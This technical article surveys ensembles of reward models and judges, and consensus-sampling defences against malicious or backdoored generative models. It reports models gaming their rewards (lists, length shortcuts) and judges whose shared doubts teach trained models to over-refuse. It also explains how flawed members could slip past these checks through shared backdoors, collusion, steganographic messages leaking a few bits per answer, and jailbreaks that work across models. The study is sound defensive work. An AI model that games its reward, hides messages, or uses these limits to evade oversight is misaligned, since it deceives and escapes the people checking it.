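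Choosing among 64 answers is a weak form of optimisation. In reinforcement learning on summaries with the smallest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues reduced the KL penalty from 0.03 to 0.01. The larger model's score then fell from −0.46 to −1.78 with a single reward model and from −0.34 to −0.82 with the mean of five. Subtracting the standard deviation did not prevent a fall, from −0.25 to −0.96.

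The trained models had learned habits that every reward model in the ensemble overrated. About half of their dialogue replies contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became short and left out numbers. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that, far from the training data, all the ensemble members extrapolate in the same wrong way.

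No rule for combining scores can correct an error that all the reward models in an ensemble share. If all five members give a bad answer a score of 2, the mean, median and minimum are all 2, and the variance is zero. Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* that the members' scores alone can't reveal a shared error, because the scores would be the same if the answer were that good.

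They also give the variance of the mean's error for J judges whose errors each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ:

variance = σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, averaging five judges reduces the error variance to 60% of a single judge's, compared with 20% if the errors are uncorrelated. At ρ = 0.5, adding more judges can't bring it below 50%.

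Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that as more reward models are averaged, the trained model's performance approaches that of a model trained on their long-run average score. That average equals the true quality if the reward models' errors cancel out, but if they share a bias, the trained model learns it no matter how many are averaged.

### Averaging the reward models' weights

Running five reward models for every answer takes a lot of compute. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) instead averages the weights of several reward models into one. As with other merges, the members must share a common ancestor, so this method can't use the separately pretrained members that worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

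Averaging reward models' weights also suppresses a flaw that few of them share more than averaging their scores does. In a simplified setting, a reward model uses a feature of the answer only if an early layer detects it and the last layer rewards it. Suppose nine out of ten reward models have learned to reward relevance and two a meaningless quirk. Averaging their scores gives relevance 0.9 of its full effect and the quirk 0.2. Averaging their weights shrinks each feature's effect in both layers, so these shares are squared, to 0.81 and 0.04. Relevance then counts about 20 times as much as the quirk instead of 4.5 times. A quirk that all ten models had learned would keep its full effect under either method.

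The experiments support this account. When Ramé and colleagues flipped 25% of the training labels, the weight-averaged model memorised fewer of the wrong labels than the score average did, and it was more accurate on new kinds of summaries. In reinforcement learning, a language model trained with WARM won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with a single reward model, as judged by the AI model that had labelled the preference data.

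WARM delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. Averaging the weights of ten reward models instead of six delayed it further without improving the best result. Ramé and colleagues tested score averaging with only two models to save computation, but WARM also outperformed score averaging when it used two.

### Results since 2025

Newer experiments give little reason to prefer the minimum in general. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) studied iterated RLHF, in which developers repeatedly collect new preferences and train again. It found that the ways of combining reward models performed similarly, and that the mean was not significantly better than the latest reward model alone. Ensembles and the minimum gained the most from larger reward models.

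Afrin and Shihab had five judges choose among 32 answers to each of 120 mathematics problems. The minimum and the penalised mean each picked a correct answer for 13 problems, the mean for 12 and the best single judge for 9. Only 44 of the problems had any correct answer among the 32, so the test is too small to tell the three rules apart. The minimum is still used, for example in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026), which is about training on preferences without a separate reward model.

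Using judges from different developers does not reliably prevent over-optimisation either. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on the average verdict of four models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Accuracy on school mathematics problems improved, then declined, while the average verdict kept rising. One of the four judges was the model being trained, so the group was less independent than the mix of developers suggests.

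Shared errors can also make a model too cautious. According to *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), when judges share a doubt, the trained model learns to refuse, and using a jury of several judges doesn't prevent this.

Averaging scores that measure different qualities can cause reward hacking even when every score is sound, because an easy gain on one quality can make up for a loss on another. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training a model on a fixed weighted sum of several rewards for mathematical reasoning. The model's responses became much shorter, which is consistent with a shortcut that earned the reward for correct formatting.

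Finding an error that the reward models share requires evidence from outside the group, such as an exact check of a mathematical answer. Such evidence is harder to get for open-ended requests. Afrin and Shihab compared two outside judges from different model families and found that the judges' scores correlated at 0.42 on mathematics problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

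## Which rules let the safest members set the level?

Taking the minimum of several reward scores gives an answer the score of its strictest judge. A veto applies the same idea to a finished system, where an output reaches the user only if every member accepts it. This is a parallel system for unsafe outputs, because one gets through only if every member fails to reject it. The system is therefore at least as safe as using its best member as the only check, regardless of how the members' errors are related.

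The drawback, as before, is that mistaken refusals accumulate. If twenty members each independently reject 2% of harmless outputs, together they reject 33%. The combined rate stays at 2% only if all the members reject the same outputs.

A veto also lets one member shut the system down by rejecting every output, whether through a fault or on purpose. A quorum, which requires approval from q of k members, keeps the system working with up to k − q members that reject everything. The system also stays safe with up to q − 1 members that accept everything, provided the others catch every unsafe output. With five members, a quorum of five tolerates four that accept everything but none that reject everything, while a quorum of three tolerates two of either kind.

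*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) measured what a panel of models loses by requiring unanimity on mathematics problems. Four models from different families answered each problem, and the panel gave an answer only if enough of them agreed.

| Test | Accuracy if the panel always answers | Answered if all four agree | Accuracy on those | Answered if three agree | Accuracy on those |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 97.9% |
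| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 94.2% | 98.5% |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 50.0% | 100% |

The harder the test, the fewer questions a panel answers if it must be unanimous. Unanimity also can't remove errors that all the members share. When the panel was unanimous, it was right only 76.9% of the time on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 70.2% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

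In medicine, agreement among models can tell us almost nothing about whether their answer is right. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) tested ways to distinguish right consensus answers from wrong ones on medical exam questions. When a right answer was paired with a wrong one, the models' final level of agreement identified the right one 51.2% of the time, barely better than chance. A score based on how the consensus had formed did so 69.6% of the time. Showing the models counter-evidence also helped, since it overturned 14.0–26.5% of the wrong answers and only 3.3–5.5% of the right ones.

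### Harm that no judge can see

A veto works only if somebody can recognise an unsafe output. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) addresses harms that inspection can't reveal. Steganography, for example, hides a message in an ordinary-looking text or picture, and earlier proofs show that even a far more intelligent inspector could not reliably detect it. A security hole planted in a long program can be just as hard to find.

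The members' probabilities can still reveal such an output. A language model's probability for a whole answer is the product of its probabilities for the successive tokens, so software can compute how likely each member was to write another member's answer. A model that hides a message in a picture gives that picture a much higher probability than an ordinary model does. People can't make this comparison because, as Kalai remarked in a talk also titled *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, 2025), nobody can look at a picture of a cat and state the probability that they would have drawn exactly that cat.

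If two members independently produce the same output and one of them is trustworthy, the output is one that a trustworthy model would write. Long outputs almost never match exactly, but similar probabilities from the members serve the same purpose.

### The origin in copyright protection

The method comes from work on a different problem. Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, wanted to stop models from reproducing copyrighted works in their training data. They split the data into two halves so that each work appears in only one, and train a model on each half. For any given work, one of the two models has never seen it. The combined model gives each output y the probability

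p(y) = min(q₁(y), q₂(y)) / Z

where q₁ and q₂ are the two models' probabilities and Z is the sum of the minimums over all outputs. Z measures the models' overlap. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they never produce the same output.

Suppose two models each recite a different memorised text half of the time and otherwise write identically. Each memorised text has a minimum probability of zero, because one of the models never produces it. Every other text has a minimum of half its usual probability, so Z is 0.5. After rescaling, the combined model never recites either memorised text.

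In general, the combined model is at most 1/Z times as likely to copy a work as the model that never saw it. That model could reproduce the work only by accident, which is extremely unlikely for a work of any significant length, so even a large 1/Z is tolerable. If a work may appear in up to m training examples, m + 1 models are enough to ensure that at least one has not seen it.

Vyas and colleagues also describe a version that starts from an ordinary model trained on all the data. This version rejects an output and tries again if the ordinary model gives the output more than 2ᵏ times the probability that either of the other two models gives it. They tested this on small images, after adding many copies of two pictures to the training data, and the ordinary model often reproduced those pictures. With k = 500, the rule rejected 3.5% of the ordinary model's images, and none of 2,000 images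 from the filtered model was a copy. Even a factor as large as 2⁵⁰⁰ can protect against copying, because they estimate the chance of generating a given picture by accident at less than 1 in 2⁷⁰⁰⁰.

### When a tiny overlap becomes a certainty

Dividing by Z can undo the protection. *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (Cohen, 2025) proves that a model built with the minimum rule can recite a training text word for word. Suppose a user describes the idea of a book. One model has memorised the book and recites it with certainty, while the other would write exactly that text once in a billion times. The minimum is one in a billion for the book and zero for everything else. Z is the sum of these minimums, also one in a billion, so dividing by it raises the book's probability to 100%.

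This is consistent with the theorem, because when Z is one in a billion the guarantee allows a billionfold increase. But it shows that a rule that always produces an answer must do so even when its members agree on almost nothing.

Cohen also proved that protection can hold for each prompt and still fail over many. Even if every answer reveals only a tiny fraction of a bit about the training data, a user who asks often enough can reconstruct all of it. The proofs show that the definition alone doesn't guarantee protection, but they use artificial models, and the method may well be useful in many ordinary settings.

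### Consensus sampling

Kalai and colleagues adapted the method to members that may be malicious, and they let the system abstain. The designer chooses s, the number of the k members assumed to be safe, and R, the maximum number of attempts. Nobody has to know which members are the safe ones. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Pick a member at random and have it generate an output y.
2. Compute the probability that each of the k members gives to y, and sort these probabilities.
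3. Accept y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest values divided by the mean of all k.
4. After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, abstain.

Suppose there are three possible outputs, a, b and the unsafe c, and three members, of which the third is flawed. With s = 2, the numbers are:

| Output | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Mean of all three | Mean of the two smallest | Chance of acceptance |
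|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 75% |
| b | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 67% |
| c (unsafe) | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 | 0% |

One attempt produces a with probability 0.4 and accepts it 75% of the time, so it returns a with probability 0.3. It returns b with probability 0.2 and never returns c, so an attempt succeeds with probability 0.5. With R = 3, the system abstains if all three attempts fail, which happens 0.5³ = 12.5% of the time. Otherwise it returns a (52.5%) or b (35%). Picking a member at random would return c 30% of the time.

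### Why the safest members set the limit

The proof follows the same steps as the example. An attempt generates y with probability equal to the mean of all k values and accepts it with probability equal to the ratio in step 3. Multiplying these two probabilities cancels the mean of all k values, so an attempt returns y with probability g(y), the mean of the s smallest values.

The chance that an attempt returns something unsafe is therefore the sum of g(y) over all the unsafe outputs. For each output, the s smallest probabilities add up to no more than the probabilities from any fixed group of s members, including the s members with the lowest unsafe rates. The chance per attempt is then at most the mean unsafe rate of those s members. There are at most R attempts, so

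unsafe rate ≤ R × (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₛ) / s

where u₁ to uₛ are the s lowest unsafe rates among the members for that prompt. The argument works for any set of outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance, and the flawed members may behave in any way at all.

This is the safest-member pattern, up to a factor of R. If members 1 and 2 in the example each moved one percentage point of probability from b to c, the guarantee would limit the unsafe rate to 3%. The actual rate would be 1.7%, compared with about 31% for a random pick.

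The abstention rate follows from the same function. If Z is now the sum of g(y) over all outputs, each attempt succeeds with probability Z, and the system abstains with probability

(1 − Z)ᴿ

A smaller s makes the rule stricter. With s = 1 it uses the minimum, as Vyas and colleagues did, and with s = k it simply follows a random member. For the three members in the example and R = 3:

| s | Z | Abstention | Unsafe rate |
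|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 72.9% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 12.5% | 0% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 30% |

With s = 1, the flawed member could stop the system from ever answering by putting all its probability on c, which would make Z zero. With s = 2, the same change would only lower Z from 0.5 to 0.45 and raise abstention to 16.6%. Kalai and colleagues prove that flawed members' effect on Z is limited in this way whenever more than half of the members are safe. For three members with one flawed, Z is at least half the overlap between the two safe ones. That overlap is 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 here, so Z is at least 0.45. The safety guarantee doesn't need a safe majority, but preventing flawed members from blocking the answer does. The geometric mean has the same blocking problem when one member assigns a zero.

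They also prove that any rule that abstains less often than this one has a higher worst-case unsafe rate relative to its safest members.

### An easy test with pictures

Kalai and colleagues tried the algorithm on 30 image prompts, such as a horse running through a meadow. All three members used the same image model, Janus-Pro-7B. Two generated ordinary pictures, and the third hid a made-up 20-digit credit card number in each of its pictures. A decoder recovered the number from all 150 pictures the researchers checked.

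| Method | Abstention | Pictures with a hidden number |
|---|---|---|
| Random member | 0% | 33% |
| Consensus sampling, R = 1 | 37% | 0% |
| R = 2 | 23% | 0% |
| R = 3 | 10% | 0% |
| R = 4 | 0% | 0% |

The researchers deliberately made the test easy and call it a sanity check. The two sound members were identical, so they overlapped completely. The flawed member gave its own picture a probability of one and every other picture zero, which made it as conspicuous as possible. Under these conditions Z is one half, and the formula predicts abstention rates of 50%, 25%, 12.5% and 6%. The results are compatible with these rates, given so few prompts. Finding no hidden numbers in 30 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to 12%.

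### Where the guarantee is weak

A guarantee that multiplies the safe members' unsafe rate is useful only if that rate is tiny. Kalai's talk gives the example of models that an attacker can jailbreak about 5% of the time. With R = 10, the guarantee would allow an unsafe rate of 50%. The method is better suited to planted security holes and hidden messages, which a sound model should almost never produce.

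The rule doesn't stop a flaw that enough members share. To defeat it with a backdoor, an attacker has to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s members, which means at least three of the five members when s = 3. Jailbreaks are a greater problem because the same wording often works on many models, even when different developers trained them.

Small risks also add up over repeated use, because the guarantee covers one prompt at a time. Kalai and colleagues show that the flawed members' influence on an answer amounts to choosing one of R samples from the safe members or abstaining. With R + 1 options, an answer can leak at most log₂(R + 1) bits, which is two bits when R = 3. Each credit card number in the image test took 67 bits to encode, so the guarantee does not rule out leaking a full card number over 34 answers.

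The rule also discards good answers that only one member could have written. Kalai and colleagues accept this because the member that writes such an answer may be the malicious one.

The most serious practical limit is how much the models overlap. Suppose two sound models differ only in how they choose between pairs of equally good wordings. One picks the first wording 60% of the time, and the other picks the second 60% of the time. Their overlap is 80% for one choice, about 4% for a hundred independent choices, and less than one in a billion for a thousand. Real models may overlap somewhat more, because a model tends to continue in the punctuation style of the text it has read, whatever its own preference. But Vyas and colleagues found differences even between models trained in the same way on different halves of one dataset. For their larger language model, the bound on the increase in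 probability averaged 0.228 bits per token. Over a 500-token answer, that adds up to 114 bits, or a factor of about 10³⁴. The chance of copying a long text by accident shrinks faster than this factor grows, but the chance of most other kinds of harm does not.

More attempts can compensate only for a modest lack of overlap. With three members and an overlap of 20% between the two safe ones, Z is at least 0.1, and 44 attempts bring the abstention rate below 1%. The guarantee then allows the combined system's unsafe rate to be up to 44 times that of the safe members.

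Narang, Tajdini and colleagues (2026) saw this problem in an experiment in *Defense via Consensus*. They fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B to end each answer with a joke, and also trained one to begin with "Eagle:" and the other with "Topaz:". Consensus sampling on whole answers, with up to 64 attempts, abstained on all 64 requests. Both models had learned to add the joke, but almost every answer contained a prefix that the other model would never write.

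### Answering instead of abstaining

*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) criticises consensus sampling for abstaining too often and for being vulnerable to flawed members that collude. Its alternative, Reliable Consensus Sampling, always answers. It makes the same R attempts but keeps the rejected outputs. If all the attempts fail, it shortlists up to s of these outputs, choosing those with the highest chances of acceptance. It then returns the shortlisted output whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum.

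The original guarantee no longer holds with the fallback, which raises the limit on the unsafe rate by (1 − Z)ᴿ times the chance that the fallback returns something unsafe. The paper argues that this term becomes negligible as R grows, but that requires reasonable overlap. If Z is 0.001, all hundred attempts in a run of 100 will fail about 90% of the time.

The last step can favour a flawed member, because that member may assign the highest probabilities. In the example with outputs a, b and c, three failed attempts often include c at least twice. The shortlist of two then contains c, and c wins because member 3 gives it a probability of 0.9. The system would return c on about 8% of requests, whereas the original algorithm never returns it.

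The paper's simulations, with up to half of the members flawed, report a "safe rate" of 77.4% for the new algorithm and 12.6% for the original. This rate is the share of requests that end with an answer from a safe member, so it counts every abstention as a failure. Subtracting the safe answers and the abstentions from 100% gives the share of requests that end with an answer from a flawed member:

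| Simulated members | Original: abstention | Original: answer from a flawed member | New: answer from a flawed member |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed minority | 71.8% | 7.8% | 17.1% |
| Half flawed | 72.5% | 11.7% | 18.5% |
| Colluding flawed members | 83.0% | 15.6% | 32.1% |

The new algorithm passed on about twice as many answers from flawed members. It also gave far more answers in total, so a smaller share of them came from flawed members (23% on average, against 48%). The better choice of algorithm depends on what happens after an abstention; abstaining is safer if a person can take over. Neither the number nor the share of answers from flawed members measures harm directly, because a flawed member can write a harmless answer. Consensus sampling is meant to accept such an answer if the safe members might have written it too.

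The paper adds a feedback step that removes whichever member gave the highest probability to an output later found to be unsafe. In the simulations, about 90% of the members it picked out were unsafe. The step works only if someone recognises the unsafe output, which is not possible for the undetectable harms that motivated consensus sampling.

### Checking agreement at every token

Narang and colleagues kept the veto but applied it to each token, so a disagreement rules out one token instead of the whole answer. Their simplest rule gives each possible next token the lowest probability that any member assigns it, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With the two joke-telling models, 305 of 320 answers ended with the joke and none began with a prefix. They then trained a new model on such answers. It did almost as well (301 of 320, again with no prefixes) and takes much less computation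 than running several members at once.

A second rule compares the members with the base model they all started from. It changes the base model's probability for a token only if every member moved it in the same direction, and then by the smallest of their changes. If the base model gives a token 10% and two members give it 50% and 38%, the rule uses 38%. If they give it 50% and 5%, it stays at 10%. (The results are then rescaled to add up to one.)

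This rule came close to letting a single sound member set the level. Narang and colleagues fine-tuned four models to recognise what users want from a voice assistant and also trained one, two or three of them on harmful medical advice. Models trained on the rule's answers gave bad medical advice in 2.5–5.0% of cases, even when three of the four members were flawed. They recognised the user's intent 86–88% of the time, up from 66% for the base model. These results are partly due to the sound base model, because the rule returns to it whenever the members disagree.

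As with other unanimity rules, taking the minimum probability lets one member block useful behavior. When one of four members had not learned to tell jokes, the minimum produced no jokes in 128 answers. A quorum rule, which uses the third-highest of the four probabilities, produced 104. But in the medical test, a quorum of three let through bad advice in 1 of 80 answers with one flawed member, 13 with two and 36 with three.

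Checking each token separately also loses the guarantee for the whole answer. Suppose one of two models has memorised a passage, and a text has begun to follow it. That model assigns the passage's next word a probability of 99.9%, and the other assigns it 10%. The minimum is 10% for this word and at most 0.1% for all other words combined, so after rescaling to a total of 100%, the memorised word has a probability of at least 99%. With the geometric mean, it has at least 91%.

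Abad, Donhauser and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright-Protected Language Generation via Adaptive Model Fusion*, address this by tracking the whole text so far. Their method, CP-Fuse, multiplies the two models' probabilities but gives less weight to the model that has assigned the text so far a higher probability, so a model loses influence as soon as the text starts to follow a passage it memorised. In tests with pairs of models that had memorised 3,000 examples each, CP-Fuse reduced copying more than 25-fold without making the text or code noticeably worse. However, the models had not been trained to defeat the rule, and Narang and colleagues did not test members that adapt to their own rule either.

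### Ways to increase overlap

On some tasks, the models' answers already overlap enough. For a yes-or-no question, two models overlap exactly as much as they agree, and chemical formulas or short factual answers leave little room for differences in style. When models phrase the same content differently, software can count similar wordings as support for each other. Narang and colleagues tested this using one model that introduced its joke with "Joke:" and another that used "Humor:". The joke appeared in 5 of 128 answers under the plain minimum and in 111 when the software matched similar phrases.

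For longer answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest steering all the members towards a common style. A small model that is too weak to hide messages could write the answer. The larger models could give it short hints and check the result. Kalai and colleagues did not test this, and a hint may carry something harmful.

They also describe a way to accept less agreement. Multiplying the chance of acceptance by 2ᴸ, up to a maximum of 100%, makes abstention much rarer, but it also multiplies the limit on the unsafe rate by 2ᴸ, or about a thousand when L = 10. They justify this risk by arguing that a malicious member would find it hard to exploit the higher limit without knowing the safe members' probabilities.
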